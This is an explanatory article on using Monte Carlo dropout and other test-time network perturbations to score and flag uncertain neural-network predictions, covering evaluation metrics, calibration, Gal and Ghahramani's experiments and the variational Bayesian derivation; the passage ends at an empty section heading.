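# Dropout and other structural changes at inference as uncertainty monitors for neural networks

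## What is an uncertainty monitor, and how is one judged?

An uncertainty monitor is a component that scores each prediction of a machine-learning system and intercepts those whose score passes a set limit. Neural networks need one because they return an answer for every input, even inputs unlike anything in their training data. One family of monitors alters the network while it is in use, running the same input several times with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how far the outputs differ. Most of these methods derive from dropout, a training technique from 2012.

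### Layers, softmax outputs and dropout

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units. A unit computes one number by multiplying the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adding up the results and passing the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A layer therefore turns an input x into y = f(Wx), where W is the table of weights and f is the nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the outputs on labelled examples move closer to the labels.

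A network that sorts inputs into classes ends with one unit per class. The raw values of these units are the logits, z, and the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one: p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. People routinely read these numbers as probabilities.

Reading the top softmax value as confidence is risky because it depends on the scale of the logits, which training settles by whatever reduces the error on the training examples. Doubling the three logits raises the top value to 0.982 and halving them lowers it to 0.665, but the answer stays the same. The formula also has no term for "none of these". Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a network that has learned to tell apes from bears and then receives a photograph of a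 house number. Its softmax layer must still divide all the probability between ape and bear, and could split it 0.99 to 0.01. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, notes that the top softmax value tends to be overconfident on ambiguous, hard or unrecognisable inputs, where a warning would be most useful.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues originally introduced dropout to prevent overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the operation as y = f(Wx) ∘ m, where m is the mask, a list with one entry per unit, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of the mask is 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. Every training iteration draws a new mask. The original method used a rate of 0.5 for the inner layers and 0.2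 for the input, and did not apply dropout to the output layer.

After training, the network runs with all its units on and multiplies each unit's output by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate. With a rate of 0.5, a unit of value 6 delivered 6 half the time during training and 0 the other half. It now delivers 3 every time, so the next layer receives the same average input.

Labach and colleagues report two common explanations of why training with dropout helps. The first is that each unit has to be useful by itself, because any other unit may be absent. The second is that the full network behaves roughly like an average over many thinned networks with shared weights, since a layer of N units has 2^N possible masks (over a million for 20 units). Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps the masks on after training and compares the outputs of different passes.

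### Score, threshold and action

Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, use the software engineering term "supervisor" for the combination of a score, a threshold and a fallback action. The score u(x) should rise with the likelihood that the prediction for input x is wrong. The system uses the prediction only if u(x) is below the threshold t, and otherwise takes the fallback action. A self-driving car can switch on its warning lights and stop at the side of the road, a diagnostic system can pass the image to a doctor, and a customer-facing system can ask the user for more information. The choice of action constrains the rest of the design, since a car in fog cannot tolerate the delay that is acceptable when referring an image to a doctor.

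One way to set the threshold is to assign a penalty to each outcome. In a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1957, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and a fixed amount c for declining to answer. If the top answer is right with probability p_max, answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p_max, so the system should decline whenever p_max is below 1 − c. At c = 0.1, it should decline every case where p_max is below 0.90. The rule requires the true probability of being right, and the softmax output is only an estimate of it.

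Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe another way to choose the threshold. Because developers cannot collect a representative sample of the failures that will occur in use, they decide what rate of false alarms they can tolerate, say 5%, and choose the threshold that produces this rate on validation data, which are examples held back from training. This only requires the score to rank cases sensibly. The false-alarm rate holds for data like the validation data, but may not hold after conditions change.

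### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Weiss and Tonella use handwritten digits to explain the usual division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a stroke could be a 1 or a 4 and no amount of training would reveal which the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. For example, a network trained only on Arabic digits has no basis for reading the Roman numeral IV as a four, and training it on Roman numerals would reduce this uncertainty.

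Both kinds of uncertainty lead to wrong answers, so a monitor meant only to stop wrong answers has to respond to both. The distinction matters more when choosing what to do next, since the ambiguous stroke calls for a question to the writer and the Roman numeral calls for new training data. Epistemic uncertainty should also be the kind that rises on unfamiliar inputs. It is doubtful, though, that actual scores separate the two kinds. Jaeger and colleagues tested two measures, each linked by theory to one kind, and the epistemic measure did not show the expected advantage on shifted data.

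### Counting errors at one threshold

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and the monitor flags 150.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Accepted | 30 | 820 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The monitor catches 70 of the 100 errors, or 70%. It raises false alarms on 80 of the 900 correct answers, or 8.9%. Coverage, the share of predictions it accepts, is 85%. Risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, is 30 in 850, or 3.5%, compared with 10% without a monitor. More than half of the flagged predictions that a doctor would have to review were correct.

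Flagging 150 predictions at random would catch about 15 errors and leave the risk at 10%. A perfect score would rank all 100 errors first, so 150 flags would catch every error along with 50 correct predictions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures a system by its distance from this ideal, which in the example is 3.5 percentage points of accuracy at 85% coverage. Some of that distance can never be closed, because no score can separate the ambiguous inputs the network got wrong from those it happened to get right.

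The 30 errors that the system accepts are "silent failures". Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, point out that they can be counted in two ways. For a patient whose scan has been accepted, the relevant figure is the error rate among accepted cases, 3.5%. Someone choosing between systems before any case has arrived needs the chance that a system will both get a case wrong and accept it, which is 30 in 1,000, or 3.0%.

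### Ranking errors across all thresholds

A poor score can look good at a single threshold, so researchers usually summarise performance across all thresholds. The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the example above gives one point on it (70%, 8.9%). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

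AUROC doesn't depend on how many errors a network makes, so it can make a less accurate network look better. Suppose one network gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.80. A second network makes the same 100 errors, ranked just as well against its right answers, plus 100 more that all score above every right answer. Its AUROC is the average of 0.80 and 1.00, or 0.90. The second network seems to have the better monitor, but it is wrong twice as often and the original errors are no easier to find.

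The problem affects dropout because averaging several altered passes can change the network's answers, and therefore which errors the score should detect. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that areas of this kind cannot be compared between models for error detection. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) counts the same property as an advantage, since AUROC "normalizes" differences in accuracy that distort other measures. AUROC is suitable for measuring how well a score separates a given network's errors from its correct answers, but choosing between complete systems requires a measure that also reflects accuracy.

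Average precision is the area under a curve that plots the share of flags that are real errors against the share of errors caught. Weiss and Tonella prefer it to AUROC because errors are usually rare. But it has the same problem. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that it also rises when a network simply makes more errors. For example, random flags are right 10% of the time when the error rate is 10%, and 20% of the time when it is 20%.

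Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. AURC improves when a network makes fewer errors as well as when its score ranks them better. Two years later Traub and colleagues, a group that overlaps with theirs, found that AURC gives too much weight to errors that the score ranks as safest. An error ranked safest of 1,000 predictions stays in the accepted set at every level of coverage, even when the set is so small that one error is a large fraction of it. It adds nearly eleven times as much to AURC as an error ranked 500th. Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all cases instead of only the accepted ones, which reduces the ratio to about two. In a comparison of 13 scoring methods on six datasets, switching to AUGRC changed the order of the methods on five. Published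 AURC rankings therefore deserve some caution where the differences are small.

### Honest probabilities

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If predictions are well calibrated, about 80% of those with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. If a bin holds 200 of 1,000 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 85%, it contributes 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 to the error.

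Calibration and ranking are separate properties, and a network can be good at one and bad at the other. A network that is right 90% of the time and assigns 0.90 to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers get the same score. A network that assigns 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated because the answers it scores at 0.98 are always wrong.

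Negative log-likelihood mixes the two qualities. It averages −log p over the cases, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A p of 0.9 contributes 0.11 and a p of 0.01 contributes 4.6, so confident errors weigh heavily. The Brier score also mixes the two, using squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. Jaeger and colleagues object to such mixed scores when the purpose is to catch errors, because a method can improve its score through calibration alone.

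Rabanser and Papernot tested how far calibration helps a monitor. They used temperature scaling, the most common correction, which divides all logits by one number T fitted on held-out data (halving the logits, as in the earlier example, is T = 2). On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it reduced the calibration error of three networks but left their distance from perfect ordering largely unchanged. If a correction keeps predictions in the same order, the monitor accepts the same cases at a given coverage. Temperature scaling can change the order of a few predictions, because the top probability depends on all the logits, but the gain is small. Some corrections do harm, such as histogram binning, which gives many predictions the same score and so makes the choice among them arbitrary.

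### Unfamiliar inputs

Much research tests whether scores separate inputs like the training data from inputs of another kind. AUROC can measure this too, with "unfamiliar" in place of "wrong", and the comparison between networks is fair because the labels are the same for every network. But detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from detecting errors. An ape of a species missing from the training data is unfamiliar, yet the network may still correctly call it an ape. Flagging it is then a success in the test for unfamiliarity and a false alarm in the test for errors. The results are reversed for a blurred bear from the familiar collection that the network calls an ape.

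Jaeger and colleagues showed that the difference matters in practice. They compared the top softmax value with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training classes, on a network that classifies images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When the test set included photographs of objects outside those classes, Mahalanobis distance did better, with an AURC of 0.185 against 0.208 for the softmax value. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, it did worse, with 0.0015 against 0.0010.

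### The two standing rivals

A monitor that runs a network many times is worth the extra computation only if it outperforms maximum softmax probability, the largest softmax output in one ordinary pass. This baseline needs no extra computation and works on any trained classifier, but not on a network that predicts a quantity, such as a steering angle, because such a network has no softmax layer. Softmax outputs are flawed as probabilities, but they are often useful for ranking predictions. None of the published methods that Jaeger and colleagues tested beat maximum softmax probability across the full range of conditions in their study.

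They also found that rounding makes it perform worse. At ordinary 32-bit precision, many high values round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. With 64-bit precision, the AUROC of one image network on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.859 to 0.949. If researchers don't account for this, a new method can appear better only because of rounding error in the method they compare it with.

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained separately from a different random start. The ensemble averages their softmax outputs and takes the largest average as its confidence. Suppose three of five networks give 0.99 to "ape" and the other two give 0.99 to "bear". Each network alone would pass a threshold of 0.90, but the average for "ape" is 0.598, so the monitor flags the case. Because averaging can reorder predictions, it can improve ranking where temperature scaling cannot, and ensembles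 of five came closest to perfect ordering in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 comparison. An ensemble of five needs five training runs, five stored sets of weights and five passes per input. MC dropout needs only one training run and one set of weights, though it also needs extra passes per input.

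## How does dropout at test time produce an uncertainty score?

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, introduced MC dropout for networks that already used dropout in training. Earlier researchers had averaged outputs over many dropout masks to improve accuracy. Gal and Ghahramani also used the differences between the outputs to estimate uncertainty. They justified this by interpreting dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference, but the computation doesn't depend on that argument.

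### The procedure

1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Run the trained network on an input with dropout still on, so that a newly drawn mask switches off some of its units.
3. Repeat with a fresh mask each time until there are T outputs.
4. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
5. Compute the spread of the T outputs and use it as the monitor's score.

The weights stay the same from pass to pass, so all the variation comes from the masks. The method has hardly changed in ten years. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network, which slides small filters across its input. The network has dropout layers throughout. After the usual training, it draws a new mask for each layer and each spectrum.

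MC dropout has to omit the usual multiplication of units by 1 − p after training, because some units are still missing in every pass. Current software usually avoids this problem by scaling during training instead. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) defines a dropout layer that divides the surviving values by 1 − p when masks are on and does nothing when they are off. With p = 0.5, a unit of value 6 becomes either 12 or 0 in a stochastic pass and stays 6 in an ordinary one.

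Running T passes takes T times as much computation as one pass, but not necessarily T times as long. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, suggest filling a batch with copies of one input. The software draws a separate dropout mask for each copy, and a graphics processor with enough capacity processes all the copies at once.

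Averaging can also change the answer. In the same paper, Gal and Ghahramani put dropout after every layer of LeNet, a small convolutional network for images. The network did badly with the usual single pass and rescaled weights, but it beat all the alternatives tested when they averaged 50 stochastic passes. For three larger published networks on CIFAR-10, averaging 100 passes lowered the error rate from 10.43% to 10.27%, from 9.37% to 9.32% and from 7.95% to 7.71%. They saw no gain on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. These tests measured only accuracy, so they do not show that the spread can identify wrong answers.

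### Switching on only the dropout layers

Software libraries usually have one switch that puts a whole network into training mode or prediction mode. Using it to turn dropout back on is a mistake if the network also contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's values to a standard mean and variance. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), these layers use the current batch's mean and variance in training mode, and moving averages collected during training in prediction mode. With the whole network in training mode, the output for one patient's scan would depend on which other scans are in the batch, and the stored averages would drift with each pass. If the batch holds only copies of one input, subtracting the batch average removes much of the information about that input, because the copies all share it.

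In *Using dropout in evaluation mode*, a PyTorch forum discussion, one user reports trying both settings on a network with batch normalisation. With the whole network in training mode, the outputs varied much more, but accuracy on familiar classes fell from 95% to 63%. This is a single anecdote, though it fits the mechanism. It also shows that a larger spread does not by itself mean a monitor is working better.

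The remedy is to put the whole network into prediction mode and then return only the dropout layers to training mode. Another PyTorch thread, *Dropout at test time in densenet*, gives a few lines of code for this, and torchbayesian's *enable_mc_dropout* function does the same. The library Lightning UQ Box instead starts from training mode and returns the batch normalisation layers to prediction mode.

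A contributor to the second thread points out that code that searches a network for dropout layers finds only dropout that the programmer registered as a layer, and misses dropout called as a function inside the network's own code. If the search finds none, dropout stays off and every pass is identical, so the spread is zero for every input and the monitor never raises an alarm. Running one input twice and comparing the outputs will reveal the problem.

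### Spread when the output is a quantity

For a network that predicts a number, Gal and Ghahramani estimate the mean and variance of the prediction as follows, where ŷ_t is the output of pass t:

mean = (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t² − mean²

The last two terms together are the sample variance of the passes. The first term, 1/τ, is the variance of the assumed measurement noise, where τ is the noise precision. Suppose five passes give steering angles of 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees, and the noise variance is 1. The mean is 21 and the sample variance is 2, so the total variance is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.7 degrees.

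The noise precision follows from the training settings as τ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nλ). Here p is the dropout rate, N is the number of training examples and λ is the weight decay, which sets how strongly training penalises large weights. The length-scale l is a prior belief about how quickly the true function varies, and a shorter l means faster variation. In practice, people often tune τ on validation data.

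τ is one number for the whole dataset, so it adds the same amount to every score. The sample variance alone therefore determines which predictions a monitor flags first. The formula has no term for measurement noise that varies between inputs.

### Spread when the output is a class

A classifier gives a list of probabilities in each pass, and there are several ways to summarise the lists from T passes. Let p_t be the list from pass t and p̄ the average of all T lists.

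Predictive entropy is H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c log₂ p̄_c, where p̄_c is the probability of class c averaged over the passes. The entropy is 0 when p̄ puts all the probability on one class, and 1 bit when p̄ divides it evenly between two. It rises when individual passes spread their probability over several classes, and also when each pass puts most of its probability on one class but that class differs between passes.

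Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single passes from the total entropy, which is the entropy of their mean prediction: I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t). *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) treats the average entropy of the single passes as the aleatoric part of the total and mutual information as the epistemic part. According to *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018), mutual information is highest on inputs where the model is uncertain on average but some settings of its weights still give confident predictions.

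The variation ratio is 1 − f/T, where f of the T passes choose the most common class. It depends only on each pass's top class, not on its confidence. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (2020) also defines a version that counts the passes that agree with the unaltered network. That version makes more sense for a system that acts on the ordinary single-pass answer and uses the stochastic passes only to check it.

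Many researchers use the variance of the softmax outputs across passes as the uncertainty score. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain why this improvised measure works reasonably well. Expanding the logarithms in the mutual information as a series gives a leading term proportional to the variance, so the two tend to rise and fall together.

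### Two inputs with the same average

Suppose a classifier has two classes and runs five passes on each of two inputs. The probabilities below are those of the first class.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Five passes | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.06 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Average entropy of single passes | 0.97 bits | 0.33 bits |
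| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.64 bits |
| Variation ratio | 0 | 0.4 |
| Softmax variance | 0 | 0.18 |

A monitor that uses predictive entropy or the top average probability must treat A and B alike. A monitor that uses mutual information with a threshold of 0.3 bits flags B and accepts A. The variation ratio and the softmax variance also distinguish A from B.

Separating the two inputs is not always an advantage. If the average of 0.60 is well calibrated in both cases, the network is wrong 40% of the time on inputs like A and on inputs like B, yet the monitor based on mutual information does not flag A. The difference does hint at the cause of the uncertainty. Every pass gives an ambiguous prediction for A, but the prediction for B depends on which units are active, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

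The variation ratio can exaggerate small differences between passes. If five passes give probabilities of 0.55, 0.53, 0.52, 0.48 and 0.47, the variation ratio is 0.4, the same as for B, because three fall above 0.5 and two below. Their mutual information is only about 0.003 bits.

All these measures miss errors that every pass makes. If five passes each give 0.99 to the wrong class, the predictive entropy is 0.08 bits and every measure of disagreement is zero. Smith and Gal note that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so both are low when the average prediction is nearly certain. This matters for adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to produce a confident wrong answer. Raising the probability of the wrong class lowers the predictive entropy, which also limits the mutual information.

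A single number also hides how the results are distributed. The passes on B averaged 0.60, but three were at 0.90 or above and two at 0.10 or below. Gal and Ghahramani expect such clusters and say the mean and variance give only a glimpse of the full distribution. *Integrating uncertainty in deep neural networks for MRI based stroke analysis* (2020) therefore also uses a histogram of the passes, which would show the two groups in B's results.

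### Extrapolating a carbon dioxide record

Some experiments in Gal and Ghahramani's 2016 paper show how the spread behaves on a few chosen inputs, and one compares predictions with outcomes on ten datasets. None ranks a network's predictions by spread and counts the errors among those with the highest spread, as AUROC and risk-coverage curves do.

Their first experiment used about 200 points from the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii. They trained networks on the earlier part of the record and had them predict the later part. The networks had 4 or 5 hidden layers of 1,024 units and a dropout rate of 0.1 or 0.2. Some used the ReLU function, which returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, and others used TanH, which flattens out at −1 and 1. They ran 1,000 passes for the plots, though 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

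None of the networks reproduced the record's regular cycle beyond the training data. An ordinary pass through the 5-layer ReLU network gave a clearly unreasonable value for a distant point, with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout on the same network also predicted badly there, but its uncertainty band widened with distance from the data. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that produces its own error bands, behaved similarly.

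The TanH network's band stopped growing, and it was so narrow that Gal and Ghahramani drew it at eight standard deviations to make it visible, whereas the other plots show two. They attribute the difference to the shape of the activation functions. Far from the data, a ReLU unit's output keeps growing with its input, so thinned networks with slightly different slopes give increasingly different predictions. TanH units level off, and so does the spread of their networks' predictions. A threshold that catches distant inputs with the ReLU network might therefore never trigger with the TanH network. The dropout rate made almost no difference to the TanH band once training had converged.

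This experiment illustrates the method but does not test it, since it covers one short series and the reader judges the bands by eye. Gal and Ghahramani's 2015 appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* adds a less favourable example, a record of solar irradiance with sections removed from the middle. The 5-layer ReLU network filled the gaps well and its uncertainty rose inside them, but Gal and Ghahramani describe it as over-confident. The Gaussian process's bands were too wide.

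Gal and Ghahramani also state in the appendix that the dropout model is not calibrated, since the scale of its uncertainty can change with the data and the network. A standard deviation of 5 is high if most cases lie between 0.2 and 2 but low if most lie between 10 and 15, so they recommend comparing each new score with the scores on the training set. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) still names weaker calibration than ensembles as the method's main drawback, and attributes it largely to the method's sensitivity to the dropout rate.

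### A rotated digit

For classification, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with dropout only before the last fully connected layer, at a rate of 0.5. They then made 12 versions of an image of a 1, each rotated further than the last, and ran 100 passes on each. The network classified the first five as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7.

For the two images the network classified as 5, the softmax values were scattered across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. One pass could therefore give 5 with high confidence and the next with almost none. Gal and Ghahramani argue that a person should label such images, and suggest entropy or the variation ratio as the uncertainty score.

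This experiment is also an illustration, because it follows one digit through one kind of distortion and sets no threshold. A monitor would need to catch all seven errors, the five images read as 7 and the two read as 5. The experiment doesn't measure how many of these a given score would flag, or how many correct readings it would also flag.

### Learning by trial and error

Another experiment used the spread to guide an agent's choices. The simulated agent moved around a two-dimensional world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for reaching green ones. Its network estimated the value of each of five actions. The usual strategy, epsilon-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise. With dropout at a rate of 0.1, the agent instead ran a single stochastic pass before each move and took the action with the highest estimate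 in that pass. Its choices varied where the passes disagreed, so it explored most where its estimates were most uncertain.

After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the epsilon-greedy agent. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because it was still varying its actions when the epsilon-greedy agent had mostly stopped exploring. This result suggests that variation between passes helps exploration, but it is weak evidence that the variation can detect errors, since an agent can learn faster from varied actions even if the variation is a poor guide to which estimates are wrong.

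### Ten regression datasets

Gal and Ghahramani came closest to testing the score in an experiment on ten standard regression datasets, ranging from 308 yacht measurements to 515,345 songs whose release year the network had to predict. They followed a 2015 set-up by Hernández-Lobato and Adams, with a network of 50 hidden units and, for most datasets, 20 random splits into training and test data. Because the network was so small, they used dropout rates of only 0.05 and 0.005. They compared dropout with two methods designed to estimate uncertainty: a variational method from 2011 and Hernández-Lobato and Adams's own probabilistic backpropagation (PBP).

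The comparison used two measures. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives the typical size of the errors and ignores uncertainty. Predictive log-likelihood measures how much probability density the model placed on the value that actually occurred:

log [ (1/T) Σ_t N(y; ŷ_t, 1/τ) ]

Each pass contributes a bell curve N centred on its output ŷ_t, with variance 1/τ. The score is the height of the average of these curves at the true value y, and a higher score is better. The score is low when the curves are narrow and far from y, or when they are wider than they need to be.

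| Dataset | RMSE, PBP | RMSE, dropout | Log-likelihood, PBP | Log-likelihood, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein structure | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 1.02 | 1.11 | −1.63 | −1.55 |

Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. Its RMSE was the lowest on seven, tied with PBP's on two at the reported precision, and higher than PBP's only on the yacht data. Gal and Ghahramani call the improvement significant, which is too strong for some results. On Boston housing, for example, the two RMSEs differ by 0.04, and each has a standard error of almost 0.2.

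The size of the lead also depended on how long the networks trained. Dropout learns slowly, so Gal and Ghahramani had given it ten times as many training rounds as PBP, which kept the running times comparable. In an October 2016 update, they multiplied the rounds by ten again. The RMSE on the yacht data fell from 1.11 to 0.72, below PBP's 1.02, and the log-likelihood rose from −1.55 to −1.38.

These results combine the accuracy of the mean, the overall width of the error bars and how the spread varies from case to case. A monitor relies on the last of these. Gal and Ghahramani's check on the Boston data helps to separate them. With the dropout rate set to 0, all passes are identical and every house gets an error bar of the same width, so the spread contributes nothing. That network still had a log-likelihood of −2.59, close to PBP's −2.57. Turning dropout on raised it to −2.46, or about 14%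 more probability density on the true price of a typical house. Part of that gain came from a more accurate mean, as the RMSE also fell from 3.07 to 2.97. These figures don't show whether the houses with the largest spread also had the largest errors.

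## Is the spread between passes a Bayesian uncertainty?

Gal and Ghahramani presented the spread between passes as an approximation to Bayesian uncertainty, the uncertainty about a network's weights that remains after training. Their derivation shows that ordinary dropout training minimises an objective from Bayesian statistics. Later papers dispute how much follows from that, mainly because the data don't affect which units the masks switch off.

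### Averaging over weights

Bayesian prediction starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all weight settings ω before any data arrive. The training data D turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more weight to settings that explain the data well: P(ω | D) is proportional to P(D | ω) · P(ω). The prediction is the average of the outputs of all the settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

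Suppose only three settings are possible, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they give "ape" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The Bayesian prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.71. The disagreement between the settings is the epistemic uncertainty. With much more data, one setting might reach a posterior probability of 0.999, and almost all the disagreement would disappear.

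A real network has far too many possible settings to list. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, chosen from a family that is easy to sample. The chosen q is the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, which is the average of log(q / posterior) over settings drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Computing it directly would require the unknown posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to minimising

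−E_q[log P(D | ω)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q means the average over settings drawn from q. The first term is low when these settings fit the data, and the second is low when q stays close to the prior. Minimising the sum finds the best q in the family, but even the best one can be far from the posterior.

### From variational inference to dropout training

The derivation uses a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of Gaussian processes of the kind used in the carbon dioxide experiment. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its covariance function sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are related. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani choose a covariance function that is an average over infinitely many random units. Approximating this average with K units turns the Gaussian process into a network layer of K units with a prior on its weights.

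Each member of the family q has a fixed weight matrix M for each layer. A random draw from it gives the weights W = M · diag(z), where the dropout mask z keeps or zeroes whole columns of M. Zeroing a column cuts all the connections leaving one unit, so drawing weights from q is the same as running a stochastic pass with a fresh mask.

For each training example, the first term of the objective is an average over every possible mask. Gal and Ghahramani estimate this average with one random mask per example. The estimate is noisy but unbiased (right on average), and it is exactly what a dropout training step computes.

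For the second term, they take a normal prior on the weights with variance 1/l², where l is the length-scale. With many hidden units, the KL divergence is then roughly ((1 − p)l²/2)‖M‖² plus a constant, where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For a regression network with noise precision τ, dividing the whole objective by τN gives

(1/2N) Σ_n (y_n − ŷ_n)² + [(1 − p)l² / (2τN)] ‖M‖²

where N is the number of training examples. The first part is the usual squared error under dropout and the second is weight decay. The two objectives match when the weight decay λ equals (1 − p)l² / (2τN), and rearranging this gives the earlier formula for τ. For classification the same steps lead to the softmax loss, with τ set to 1.

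The match explains why MC dropout can be used on an existing dropout network without retraining. It also determines how weight decay should change with the amount of data. With p = 0.1, l = 1 and τ = 1, λ should be 0.00045 for 1,000 examples and 0.000045 for 10,000. Keeping 0.00045 for the larger dataset is equivalent to assuming ten times the noise variance, or a length-scale about three times as long.

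Almost any positive weight decay corresponds to some combination of noise and length-scale, so the match does not show that the implied beliefs are sensible. It also does not show that q is close to the posterior. Training adjusts M, but how often each unit is dropped depends on a rate that someone chose beforehand.

### The spread of one linear unit

A single linear unit shows what the passes measure. The unit adds up contributions c_i, each an input multiplied by its weight. With dropout and the usual rescaling, a contribution becomes c_i/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and 0 otherwise. Its average is still c_i, and its variance is c_i² · p/(1 − p). The masks are independent, so the variances add:

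variance = [p/(1 − p)] Σ_i c_i²

All three units in the table below have an ordinary output of 1.0.

| Contributions | Standard deviation at p = 0.1 | Standard deviation at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| One of 1.0 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 5 and −4 | 2.13 | 6.40 |

The spread depends on the dropout rate and on how the evidence is distributed over the units. It is small when many units each contribute a little, larger when one unit contributes everything, and largest when large contributions cancel each other. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so the training data can affect the spread only through the weights.

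*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) attributes the greater variation in predictions at higher dropout rates to the removal of more of what the network learned in training. The formula gives a simpler explanation, since raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the standard deviation of any linear unit, whatever it has learned.

The comparison with an exact Bayesian answer is less favourable. One example is a linear model with two on/off inputs that are never on together. The first input was on in 1,000 training examples and the second in two, and the outputs averaged 1 in both cases. The prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. For an input seen n times, the exact posterior has a mean of n/(n + 1) and a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1). Minimising the dropout objective derived above gives a weight of n/(n + 1) before masking, the same as the posterior mean.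 The derivation uses masks without rescaling, so each pass outputs either that weight or 0, and at p = 0.1 the average over passes is 10% below the posterior mean.

| | Input seen 1,000 times | Input seen twice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior standard deviation | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Dropout spread at p = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The exact calculation gives much more uncertainty for the rare input, but dropout gives a larger spread for the common one. Weight decay has pulled the rare input's weight towards zero, so switching it off changes the output less. A deep network could still behave better, because unfamiliar inputs may activate its units in unusual or conflicting ways that affect the spread, but the derivation doesn't guarantee this.

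### Does more data narrow the spread?

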